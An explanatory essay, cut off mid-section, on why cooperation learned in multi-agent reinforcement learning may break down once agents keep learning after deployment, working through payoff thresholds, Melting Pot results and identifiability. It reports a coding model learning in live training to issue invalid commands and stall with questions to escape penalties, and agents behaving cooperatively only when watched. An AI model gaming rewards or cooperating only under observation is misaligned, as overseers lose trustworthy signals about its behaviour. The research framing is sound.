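# Why cooperation learned in multi-agent training may fail when agents keep learning after deployment

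## Cooperation, training and learning after deployment

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that brought more reward more frequent. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train in one environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Such agents can learn to cooperate even though each pursues only its own reward, because cooperating increases that reward in the training environment. It is less clear what happens to that cooperation when the agents leave the training environment and keep learning elsewhere.

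Suppose two agents learn to harvest the same orchard, where apples grow back slowly and either agent could strip the trees on any day. In training, when one agent takes everything, its partner does the same for weeks afterwards, and both end up with too few apples. Eventually both settle on taking half. A developer then moves one of them to another orchard, where the other picker accepts whatever is left and never retaliates. At first the agent still takes half, and if it could not change, it would continue to do so. But it is still learning from the results of its actions. One day it takes somewhat more than its share and the other picker does not retaliate, so it tries again the next day. Within a month it is taking all the apples. Nobody has tampered with the agent, and it now earns more reward than it did by taking half.

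### The game behind the orchard

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it has observed, and a co-player is another agent whose actions affect one's own reward. To write down a situation like the orchard, researchers use a Markov game. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, build the two-player version from a set of states, a function that gives each player its own partial view of the state, a set of actions for each player, a rule for the probability of each next state once both have acted, and a reward function for each player. A policy turns a player's view into probabilities over its actions. When both players follow their policies from a starting state s₀, player i can expect a long-term payoff of

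Vᵢ(s₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where aₜ stands for both players' actions at step t, rᵢ is player i's reward, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent that answers yesterday's greed needs yesterday in its observations, so in games with punishment the policy reads the history of play as well as the present scene.

The orchard is a social dilemma because each player gains by defecting (here, taking everything), but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

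| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets a higher reward by defecting whatever its co-player does, 5 instead of 3 if the co-player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. Defection is therefore its best response, meaning the policy that gives an agent the highest reward given its co-players' policies. The same is true for the co-player, so mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. Both players then get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

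Leibo and colleagues test for a dilemma with a list of inequalities, all of which these payoffs satisfy. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (3 > 1) and being exploited (3 > 0). It also beats taking turns at exploiting each other, since two rounds of mutual cooperation give each player 6, while one round in each role gives 5. The final condition is a motive to defect, which can be greed (5 > 3), fear (1 > 0) or, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both.

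Cooperation can become a best response in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet repeatedly and each can reward or punish what the other did before. Suppose the discount factor is γ = 0.9 and the co-player cooperates until the agent first defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating throughout gives the agent a return of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. Defecting throughout gives it 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a return of 5 + 9 = 14, so cooperation is a best response. If the co-player instead cooperates no matter what, defecting throughout returns 50, while cooperating still returns 30. The agent's reward function and discount factor are the same in both cases. The two co-players also behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so it can tell them apart only by defecting once or by watching how they treat another player.

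### How an agent goes on learning

*Cooperative Agents*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's curriculum, distinguishes static agents, which do not develop further in deployment, from continually learning agents, which do. This distinction is useful but coarse, because runtime learning can take place in an agent's beliefs, context or weights. Runtime learning here means any change in an agent's behaviour after deployment that comes from new evidence.

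An agent may hold explicit beliefs, such as a probability that the other picker will retaliate, and use a planner to choose the best course given those beliefs. When a new observation changes the probability, the planner runs again. The agent's behaviour can stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly, when the probability crosses the point where a different plan becomes better. A general agent, one that can model an unfamiliar situation and plan in it, might not need the lucky accident in the orchard. It could watch the other picker tolerate a greedy neighbour and infer that retaliation is unlikely.

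In in-context learning, a neural network's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets) stay constant. The network takes the history of the episode as input, and its actions change as that history grows, without a separate store of beliefs. Large language models adapt to their prompts in this way. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the strategies that arise in sequence models as learning algorithms that run inside a single episode.

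The remaining possibility is that training never stops. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, trains its model Composer this way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor serves a version of the model to customers, turns their responses into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, checks the new version against its test suites and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

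The same account, which is the company's own, describes two cases in which Composer learned unwanted behaviour. The pipeline at first discarded examples containing invalid tool commands, so Composer learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Engineers caught both problems and changed the reward. In both cases, a model in live use shifted towards behaviour that escaped the usual penalty, although neither case involved a co-player it could betray.

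An agent can learn after deployment even if its weights, unlike Composer's, do not change. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a recurrent network on many tasks from one family and then froze its weights. The network still adapted to new tasks because it carried an internal state from one step to the next, so each action depended on all its observations, actions and rewards in the episode so far. Tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the co-player's last move, is a simpler fixed policy that responds to history. Another is the rule "take half until two weeks pass without retaliation, then take everything". Anyone watching the orchard would say that an agent following this rule had learned to defect, even though the rule itself never changed.

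The difference is one of degree, and much of it depends on how long experience survives. The 2016 agent lost its internal state at the start of each episode. In the set-ups that *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) covers, the environment resets between episodes but the agent's memory carries over, still without any change to the weights. Written memory lasts longer still. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a system in which a language-model agent writes a short rule after each conversation and stores it on a server. Rules that one model had collected on simulated bank-service tasks raised another model's success rate on the same tasks by 22 percentage points, and by about 7 when the models swapped roles. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, so some caution is warranted about the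 size of the gain. Still, an agent with access to such a store could in principle learn that greed goes unpunished without ever having been greedy itself.

Weight updates differ from the rest in one practical way. Before release, a developer can feed the network invented histories and see how it responds, but once the weights are updated, those results describe a network that is no longer in use.

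### What can differ from training

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets later. For cooperation, it helps to ask whether the difference lies in the task, the co-players or the agent itself.

The task can change even when the agents in it stay the same. Leibo and colleagues built a game, Gathering, in which two players collect apples for one point each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove a player for a while. Firing earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out, and trained agents for 40 million steps in each version. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and were much less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removals were short. The experiment shows that these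 two settings can strongly affect how aggressive agents become under the same learning rule. It does not show a peaceful agent becoming aggressive after moving to a different version, because each pair trained in its own version from the start.

An agent's co-players can change while its environment stays the same. *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady et al., 2025) lists unfamiliar partner policies, new tasks and altered roles among the changes that a trained policy may meet in deployment. It asks evaluators to state what changes, when it changes, and how the agent is allowed to adapt. Reports of cooperation with unfamiliar partners often need that last item, because cooperating with a newcomer from the first round is a different test from cooperating only after further training.

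Runtime learning can also directly change the agent's own abilities. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks: repairing one code repository, operating one suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing queries to one database. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. The agent succeeded 28.8% of the time without adaptation, 49.4% with its past attempts kept in context, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning also updated its weights.

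A gain of that size matters for a social dilemma because the payoffs an agent can reach depend on its abilities. If a picker is too slow to strip the trees before its partner reacts, sharing is its best option. If it becomes three times as fast, stripping them may become the better choice, even with the same orchard and partner. The study offers no direct evidence of this because none of its tasks had a co-player. It did find that agents that worked from their past attempts became more successful but often skipped inspecting the current task and verifying their answer. Adding reinforcement learning helped restore those habits.

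### Why co-players are a special case

An agent may be able to influence other agents, but it can't influence changes such as the weather. In *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir gives the example of a child who gets wet in a playground, either from rain or from a new kid with a water gun. The child can't do anything about the rain, but the new kid might listen. An agent that treats both as "environment" misses that it could influence the other agent, and that the other agent may be learning about the agent itself.

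Much of multi-agent reinforcement learning uses naive learners, which improve their own reward while treating other agents as a fixed part of the environment. The players in Gathering learn this way. Leibo and colleagues note that, to each player, the other's learning therefore looks like a gradual change in the environment's rules. A learning-aware agent takes into account how its actions change what its co-players learn. It looks for a best response to their learning process rather than to their current behavior.

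*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the actions and adaptations of other agents as a key source of distributional shift. It says that methods designed for a single agent often ignore this source or at best model it as external. Part of the difficulty is that a training run can sample only a small part of what other agents might do.

But mixed motives cause more serious trouble. Agents that want the same thing can fail to cooperate because they hold different conventions, like two people who step to the same side in a corridor, and a common language might easily fix that. When agents' interests partly conflict, cooperation also depends on what each believes the other will accept, and beliefs formed with one set of counterparts may be badly wrong about the next. Hammond and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a negotiating agent that trained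 against too narrow a range of tactics and enters a high-stakes negotiation with catastrophic overconfidence.

They add that co-players will keep changing, because agents and their designers have an incentive to keep adapting to everyone else. This makes the orchard problem harder than the story above suggested. If the second picker also learns, it may start to retaliate once its trees are bare. The agent then faces behavior that its own actions caused and that it did not encounter in training or on the first day in the orchard.

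### Train first, or learn throughout

In 2020 Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict between AI systems, asked in an online discussion how rival laboratories would train their systems to deal with one another. He had been working on the problem in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), which treats the agents that developers deploy as moves in a game between those developers. He raised the possibility that a laboratory might train its system against copies of other laboratories' agents, perhaps with private information masked, or that developers might train their systems together in a shared simulator. A system might also train only with copies of itself, or with a range of counterparts built for the purpose.

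Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, doubted the assumption that systems would be trained first and then deployed. He guessed that this approach would at some point give way to systems that learn continually on the job, and that any powerful AIs in a world of several rival developers would learn this way. They might train against their own copies early on, but they would learn from each other in the field. He thought they were unlikely to train against other laboratories' agents without strong advocacy, since developers would by then guard their code closely. He called all of this guesswork. Clifton answered that overseers could still coordinate joint training after deployment. Another participant pointed to trading algorithms and social media feeds, where a system may learn only from the real world, with co-players that researchers cannot choose.

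Six years later, the guess has proved only partly right. Most language-model agents still run on weights that stay frozen after deployment. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and Tablan and colleagues add that such agents discard nearly all the experience they gather. The agents that do learn after deployment mostly rely on external memory. Shivam, in *AI agents are turning past work into test beds and reusable knowledge*, describes work at Google and Microsoft on turning records of past tasks into procedures that later agents can use.

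Freezing an agent's weights does not guarantee that it will keep cooperating, because memory and context can still change its behavior. If Kokotajlo was right that developers would guard their code, an agent will mostly have trained with copies of itself and other agents from the same developer during its reinforcement learning before deployment (its RL pretraining). In that case, it will first meet rival developers' agents after deployment, when some of them will also be learning.

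## What an agent learns when it is trained to cooperate

How an agent treats a rival developer's agent when they first meet depends on why it cooperated in training. Its training record often doesn't show why, because different internal causes can produce the same behaviour. If an agent takes half the apples in the orchard every day, there are at least four possible explanations.

The simplest thing an agent can learn is a habit. In that case, training made "stop at half" the likely action whenever the agent's observations resembled the orchard it trained in, but the network doesn't represent why stopping was wise. The agent may instead believe that its partner punishes greed and that the punishment would outweigh the benefit of extra apples. It may also have learned to value sharing in itself, whether or not its partner punishes greed. Finally, training may have given the agent a rule for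 learning about co-players. Tit-for-tat is a very simple example, and a more elaborate rule might use the history of play to infer what sort of partner the agent has.

In the familiar orchard these agents all behave alike. They come apart when something changes.

| What training instilled | The partner stops retaliating | The orchard looks different but the incentives are the same | The partner always takes everything |
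|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps taking half | Unpredictable | Keeps sharing, unless training included such partners |
| Belief that greed brings punishment | Takes more once the belief changes | Keeps taking half | Takes what it can, since restraint gains nothing |
| Preference for cooperating | Keeps taking half, unless the extra apples outweigh the preference | Keeps taking half, if it can tell what sharing means there | May keep sharing and lose out |
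| Rule for learning about co-players | Depends on the rule | Keeps taking half, if it can still read its partner | Takes what it can |

Tit-for-tat keeps sharing with a partner that never retaliates, whereas a rule that occasionally tests its partner will discover that it can exploit this one. A habit of cooperating holds up well when the incentives change but poorly when the surroundings do, at least while the agent's weights stay fixed. Real agents probably learn a mixture of rules and habits, because trial-and-error training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour.

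### Gathering and Wolfpack

Gathering, the 2017 apple game with the beam, shows how little the training algorithm itself has to do with cooperation. Each player learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the long-term reward of taking action a when its view of the game is s. The algorithm then corrects the estimate with each remembered step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

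Here r is the reward that followed, s′ is the next view, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the correction. The player usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The formula has no term for the other player or for fairness. Players leave each other alone when the estimate for firing the beam is lower than the estimate for walking to the next apple.

The networks were also small and had no memory, so a player could respond to a shot fired fifty steps earlier only if its effects were still visible. Long-running reciprocity is therefore unlikely to explain why players stayed peaceful when apples were plentiful. It seems more likely that they learned a habit suited to those conditions, since firing takes time that a player could spend collecting apples.

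Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often a player fired while both were in the game. Early in training, players became more aggressive in scarce orchards than in plentiful ones, and the difference mostly lasted. Where further training changed the firing rate, it nearly always raised it. The researchers then matched peaceful policies from the plentiful orchards against aggressive ones from the scarce orchards. The resulting payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, so a peaceful policy earned less against an aggressive opponent than another aggressive policy would have.

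In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey. If either wolf catches it while the other is close enough, both get a team reward. The wolves hunted together more when the researchers increased this reward or widened the distance that counted as close. Cooperating takes skill because each wolf has to coordinate its movements with its partner's.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents with larger networks fired more often in Gathering at every level of scarcity, but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. A plausible explanation is that fighting is harder to learn than peaceful play in Gathering, while teamwork is harder to learn than hunting alone in Wolfpack. If so, some agents in Gathering were peaceful only because they had never become good at fighting. This fifth explanation for restraint is a concern for agents whose abilities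 grow after deployment, because they may then learn to fight.

### Paying Alice to cooperate

Agents that learn only from their own rewards often end up defecting against each other, even where cooperation is also an equilibrium. Researchers have therefore tried changing the rewards, some by penalising unequal outcomes and others by giving agents an extra reward for changing what other agents do (social influence).

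Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the influence reward in an online discussion. Suppose Alice and Bob play an iterated prisoner's dilemma for money. Each gets $2 in a round if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Someone offers Alice an extra $5 a round if she always cooperates. She then gets at least $5 a round by cooperating and at most $3 by defecting, so she always cooperates. Bob, who has no such offer, always defects, because he gets $3 by defecting against Alice and only $2 by cooperating. Without the bonus this would not be an equilibrium, because Alice could switch to defecting and get $1 instead of nothing.

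Shah worried that something similar happens when agents share a limited resource. Agents with an influence reward spend more time finding and sharing useful information, so they take less from the commons. The group's score rises, but he doubted that the agents had learned to cooperate. A higher group score is weak evidence of cooperation, because the score also rises in his example of Alice and Bob, even though Bob is exploiting her. Leaving the bonus aside, the two earn $3 a round together, compared with $2 when both defect.

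Another participant asked what was missing from "this thing that isn't learned cooperation", given that it worked. Shah replied that the technique probably wouldn't lead to cooperation in environments other than tragedies of the commons, and that any extra reward that influenced the agents' actions might have the same effect. He granted that the agents' messages should be true and useful to their listeners, who would otherwise learn to ignore them, but he thought it was unclear whether the messages were useful to the whole group.

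Alice's cooperation is real to Bob as long as someone keeps paying her for it. When the payment exists only in training, she might still cooperate afterwards out of habit if her weights are fixed. But if she keeps learning from the game's own payoffs, she will find that $1 is better than nothing and stop cooperating, unless the bonus also gave her a lasting preference for cooperating, which paying for a behaviour doesn't guarantee.

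### Training with uncertain loyalties

A natural test is to change the rewards during training and then remove the change. Baker (2020) did this in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. A learning agent is known to cooperate when paired with a fixed tit-for-tat player, but two learning agents paired with each other often settle on defection. Neither meets a partner whose behaviour gives it a reason to cooperate. Baker wanted to create more varied partners without writing them by hand.

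Each training episode used a random table T, and each agent's training reward was an average of everyone's payoffs, weighted by the agent's row of the table. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 4 and its victim got −2. Suppose an agent puts weight w on its co-player's payoff and 1 − w on its own. If the co-player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 4(1 − w) − 2w, or 4 − 6w, so cooperating is better when w is above one third. The threshold is the same if the co-player defects, so in a single round an agent's weight determines whether it should cooperate.

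Each agent saw only a noisy copy of the table, with its own random amount of noise, and knew how noisy its copy was. An agent might know that it had a stake in its partner's success while the partner knew little about their relationship. Baker hypothesized that an agent that can't tell friend from foe must watch what the other does.

He then evaluated the agents in the original game, without shared rewards or noise. Agents trained without the random table defected throughout. Those trained with it cooperated with each other, and they defected more often against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Because the agents no longer had a stake in their partner's payoff, a shared reward alone can't explain this behavior. They seem to have learned a rule for responding to co-players, which their recurrent networks carried out from memory.

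In a three-player version, the agent under test watched the others play and met one of them only in the last round. It defected far more often if that player had been defecting against others. Reputation did not reliably affect behaviour over longer stretches. When an agent first played with a cooperative partner and later had to choose how to treat that partner and a known defector, it favoured the partner by up to 60% in some runs.

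Baker also tried removing parts of the design. When both agents saw the same noisy copy of the table, they never learned to reciprocate and both ended up defecting. When they saw separate copies with equal amounts of noise, they learned to cooperate, but often kept cooperating with a player that always defected. Only agents with separate copies and different amounts of noise became strongly reciprocal. The payoffs of the underlying game were the same each time, so changing how much each agent knew about the relationship was enough to produce reciprocators, easy victims or defectors.

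The agents may have all defected because, with identical information, they had no need to study each other. They could cooperate whenever their apparent stake in the other's payoff was large. In the evaluation that stake was zero, so they defected. However, in two larger games, one about overharvesting apples and one about cleaning a shared river, random preferences raised the group's reward even without the noise that created uncertainty.

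In most of Baker's environments, agents generally did better in the evaluation when they were told that they were uncertain about their relationships, even though there was no noise. Some of their good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on being unsure who was a friend. Baker did not test whether the trained agents would stop reciprocating if they kept learning against a partner that always cooperated.

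### Why behaviour may not reveal its cause

Baker could set the agents' preferences to zero because he had built those preferences into the game. An outsider can only observe a trained agent's behaviour, and several explanations may fit that behaviour no matter how long the outsider watches.

In the ultimatum game, a Proposer suggests how to divide $10 and a Responder accepts or rejects the split. If the Responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Rohin Shah, in his Alignment Newsletter, describes a Responder who plays many rounds and rejects every split that would give it less than $4. It may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it may have committed itself to refusing unfair splits. Both explanations fit every round, so more rounds of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Now suppose an observer who assumes the Responder is building a reputation plays a single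 game against it, with no future rounds. The observer offers only $1, because a reputation would be worthless in that game. If the Responder was in fact committed to refusing unfair splits, it rejects the offer and neither player gets anything.

Shah was summarising work by Jesse Clifton. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, calls a model unidentifiable when other candidate models predict exactly the same observations. He gives the Responder two parameters. F measures how much it dislikes an unfair split in itself, and I measures how much future benefit it expects from rejecting one. For an offer s, as a share of the pot, anything below 0.4 counts as unfair, and the Responder compares

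accepting: s − F
rejecting: I

A Responder accepts an unfair offer s only if s is greater than F + I, where F measures its dislike of unfairness and I its concern for reputation. Its behaviour in repeated games therefore reveals only the sum of F and I. Clifton compares a Responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 to one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. In repeated games, both reject any offer below 0.2. In a one-off game, reputation doesn't matter, so I drops out. The first Responder, which cares more about fairness, then accepts only offers above 0.15, while the second, which cares more about reputation, accepts anything above 0.05.

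A Proposer who thinks both types equally likely should offer slightly more than 0.15, which either would accept, and keep about 0.85. But if the Proposer is 90% sure that it faces the reputation-builder, an offer just above 0.05 has an expected value of about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is slightly better. A Responder that dislikes unfairness would reject that offer. The lower offer is better only above about 89% confidence, so the example requires a Proposer who is very confident and wrong. Clifton acknowledges that he set it up to favour a bad outcome. He argues that no amount of evidence from the repeated game would have reduced the Proposer's confidence, because both models predicted that evidence equally well.

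A trained agent may cooperate because it believes that doing so will build its reputation, which is a belief about consequences, or because it dislikes unfairness, which is a preference. As long as the pickers in the orchard expect to meet again tomorrow, an observer can't tell from their daily behaviour which of these keeps them honest. A developer could set up a final round with a stranger, but the result is informative only if the agent believes that the round is final. Clifton adds that agents sometimes act to hide their private information. An agent that shares to protect its reputation has good reason to act like one that shares on principle, particularly when someone is watching.

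### Melting Pot and unfamiliar co-players

A more practical approach is to give an agent new partners and see whether it still cooperates. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a large test of this kind. Researchers can train their agents for as long as they like in a game's physical world, called the substrate. The test then places some of those agents in the same substrate with a background population of bots they have never encountered. Because the substrate is familiar, a drop in performance should come mainly from the change of partners.

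In some scenarios the trained agents are the majority, which tests whether they can still cooperate when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In others they are the minority and have to learn the majority's conventions. Another test fills every place with copies of a single agent, which identifies agents that do well only when others do the unrewarding work. The score is the trained agents' average reward, rescaled so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Agents may not be trained further during the test, although their recurrent networks can still respond to earlier events in the episode.

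The first release had about 85 scenarios in 21 substrates. Its designers trained agents with three learning algorithms, for a billion steps each, and also trained prosocial versions that shared their rewards. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. In two coordination games, two of the three prosocial versions matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random with strangers. They had practised only cooperative strategies, so defectors could exploit them. Baker had warned that agents trained only with cooperators would be unprepared for defection. But in Clean Up, where players must leave the berries to clean a shared river, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than random, because the shared reward got them to do the cleaning that selfish agents avoided.

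*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. In three groups of substrates, including the cooking games, the agents scored very close to random. In one cooking scenario, an agent that moved at random beat all the trained ones because it stayed out of the way of the competent bots. The scores were misleading in Coins, a social dilemma, where every trained agent seemed to do well only because the random agent did so badly that it stretched the scale. When the researchers watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

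A later Melting Pot contest, meant to reward cooperation with strangers, had a related problem. It drew 23 teams, and the final round tested their entries in 51 scenarios that the teams had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared each entry's results with the cooperative demands of each scenario and used a statistical model to estimate the entries' abilities. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that did not call for cooperation, and some lower-ranked entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The contest's organisers reported that the winner used a hard-coded policy tailored to particular substrates, which is close to a pure habit.

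*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports some progress with agents that predict what an unfamiliar partner intends to do. They did best among the compared methods in a two-player version of Melting Pot's cooperative mining game and in a kitchen game where each agent saw only a 5 × 5 patch around itself and had to work with 12 partners with different preferences. These results support the idea that training can instil a useful rule for learning about co-players. They don't show whether the agents would stay cooperative when defecting earns more reward, because both players in these games have the same goal.

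All of these tests also use co-players that don't learn. Melting Pot's bots can respond to what other agents do. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans only when others are cleaning. But its rule never changes, so a trained agent can't make it more willing to cooperate or quicker to retaliate. The agents under test don't train further either, so a good score shows that they cooperated with some unfamiliar co-players, but not that they would still cooperate after months of learning which bots they can exploit.

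Melting Pot hints at what further training might do. To estimate a rough upper limit for the scores, it trained selfish "exploiters" directly against the bots, each in a single scenario, for up to a billion steps. The exploiters often set the top score, but they failed in Clean Up and in one of the apple-harvesting games, because those games required cooperation and the exploiters pursued only their own reward. They did not start out as trained cooperators, so their results can't show cooperation breaking down. They also had the advantage of playing against bots that weren't learning, which a deployed agent may not have. A co-player that was also learning would probably have changed its behaviour long before the billionth step.

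## How new beliefs can turn a cooperator into a defector

The forum user ozb proposed training AI systems by reinforcement learning in a simulated world of agents with very unequal intelligence. Nearly every agent could expect to meet a much smarter one eventually, and a crowd of weaker agents could defeat a stronger one. Food would be plentiful, but agents would need each other's help to get it, and the rewards would favour tit-for-tat with a bias towards cooperation. The user hoped agents would learn to respect less intelligent beings because they wanted the same respect from more intelligent ones.

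In the discussion under the post, *half baked alignment idea*, another participant objected that distributional shift would undo this training. An agent that could still update its beliefs might notice that, in the real world, it did pretty well without cooperating with humans. The participant thought that runtime updating would make any earlier conditioning by reinforcement learning "pretty much useless", and that an agent unable to update its beliefs could not be a general intelligence anyway. Written out as premises, the argument is:

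1. The agent learned to cooperate because cooperation paid in training.
2. The agent keeps track of whether cooperation still pays, and acts on what it finds.
3. Deployment differs from training.
4. Therefore the agent stops cooperating.

The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because cooperation could also be more rewarding in deployment than in training. Premise 3 must be that the agent would do better by defecting in deployment, and premise 2 must include that the agent can learn this.

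Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if it only describes training, but the argument works only if the agent itself cooperates because it expects to benefit. An agent that cooperates from habit, or because it prefers cooperating, may not fit that description. So the objection applies most directly to an agent whose cooperation depends on a belief about consequences, and for that agent we can calculate when the belief becomes too weak to sustain cooperation.

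### When cooperating is the better bet

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma from before, an agent earns T = 5 for defecting while its co-player cooperates, R = 3 for mutual cooperation and P = 1 for mutual defection. The agent now faces one of the two co-players from that example, either a punisher, which cooperates until the agent defects and then always defects, or a pushover, which always cooperates. It doesn't know which, and assigns probability p to the punisher.

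If the agent always cooperates, its return is R / (1 − γ) against either kind, where γ is the discount factor. If it always defects, its return is T / (1 − γ) against a pushover and T + γP / (1 − γ) against a punisher. Multiplying a return by 1 − γ gives the steady reward per round that would be worth the same, which makes the two plans easier to compare:

cooperating: R
defecting: p[(1 − γ)T + γP] + (1 − p)T = T − pγ(T − P)

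Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ T − pγ(T − P), which rearranges to

p ≥ (T − R) / (γ(T − P)).

The top of the fraction is what the agent gains in a round by defecting against a co-player that still cooperates. The bottom is what it loses in later rounds if the co-player punishes it, discounted because the punishment starts one round later. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 2 / 3.6, or about 0.56. An agent that is 80% sure it faces a punisher should therefore cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3 a round, while defecting is worth 5 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 4 = 2.12.

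More complicated plans don't improve on these two. Once a punisher has started to defect, the agent gets 1 a round by defecting and would get 0 by cooperating again. Cooperating for ten rounds and then defecting only delays the same gamble, because cooperating reveals nothing about the co-player. While the agent cooperates, it can learn about p only from another source.

### Three changes that make defection pay

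Each row of this table after the first changes one thing about the example and leaves the rest alone.

| What changes | Agent's p | Threshold | Cooperating, per round | Defecting, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.56 | 3 | 2.12 |
| The co-player lets someone else's defection pass | 0.29 | 0.56 | 3 | 3.97 |
| γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.40 |
| P rises from 1 to 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 3 | 3.20 |

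In the second row, the agent watches a third player defect against the co-player, and the co-player does nothing about it. Suppose a pushover always lets this pass, and a punisher does so one time in ten (though it would certainly punish the agent). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the co-player is a punisher falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29.

A single observation is enough to turn this agent into a defector, even though it has never tried defecting. Defecting is still a risk, because in 29% of such cases the co-player is a punisher. The agent then gets the equivalent of 1.4 a round, instead of the 3 it would have got from continued cooperation.

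The result also depends on how strong the evidence is. If punishers overlooked a third of the defections against them by other players, p would fall only to 0.57 and the agent would keep cooperating, although a second such observation would lower p to 0.31. If the agent had instead seen the co-player punish the third player, p would have risen to 1. An agent that starts at 0.8 should expect to see such punishment 72% of the time, so watching how the co-player responds to a defection will more often support the agent's cooperation than end it.

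In the third row the agent's opinion of its co-player stays the same, but the future matters less. At γ = 0.5, cooperating only ties with defecting even if the agent is certain that defection will be punished, and below 0.5 no belief about the co-player makes cooperating the better choice. γ can fall without the agent becoming impatient. If the agent values every round equally but thinks that any round could be the last, γ is the probability that the game continues. An agent that learns that its partner is about to leave, or that its own deployment ends next week, has much less to lose from punishment.

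An agent that knows nothing about when the game will end may reasonably keep cooperating. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had language models exchange messages and play 15 rounds with these payoffs, without telling them how long the game would last. Their average cooperation rate stayed between 89% and 95% through the final round. The paper's first version compared the models' play with the standard for a game of known length, where reasoning backwards from the last round leads to defection in every round. The revised version withdraws that comparison because players who are confident enough that the game will continue can cooperate in equilibrium. It also notes that cooperation among human players tends to break down in the late rounds when they know which round is last.

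The fourth row describes an agent that no longer needs others. It now gets 2.5 a round when cooperation breaks down, perhaps because it works faster or has found tools that do its partner's share. It still prefers mutual cooperation, which gives it 3, but the punishment is now so mild that an 80% chance of it no longer deters the agent from defecting. If P rose above about 2.78, even certain punishment wouldn't. The agent could discover this without defecting, for example during a week when its partner is away.

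This case seems the most worrying for agents that become more capable after deployment, and it is the closest to what the forum participant had in mind. The co-player can restore cooperation in the second row by showing that it does punish, but in the fourth row that works only while the punishment still hurts the agent enough. If the co-player still gets 1 when both defect, it loses 2 a round when cooperation ends, while the agent loses only 0.5.

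A fixed policy that never used such evidence would keep cooperating in all four rows and earn 3 a round. Its co-player would also earn 3, instead of nothing or the payoff for mutual defection. But the same policy would keep cooperating with a co-player that always defected, and would earn 0 every round.

### Whether language models follow the incentives

The calculation assumes an agent that works out which action has the highest payoff and takes it. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested something close to this, with the same payoffs, in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They put two language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, into tournaments with ten hand-written strategies such as tit-for-tat. Each tournament began with two copies of every player and ran for five phases. Between phases, higher-scoring players gained copies at the expense of the others.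 The researchers prompted the models to maximise their total score and told them the chance that the game would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%.

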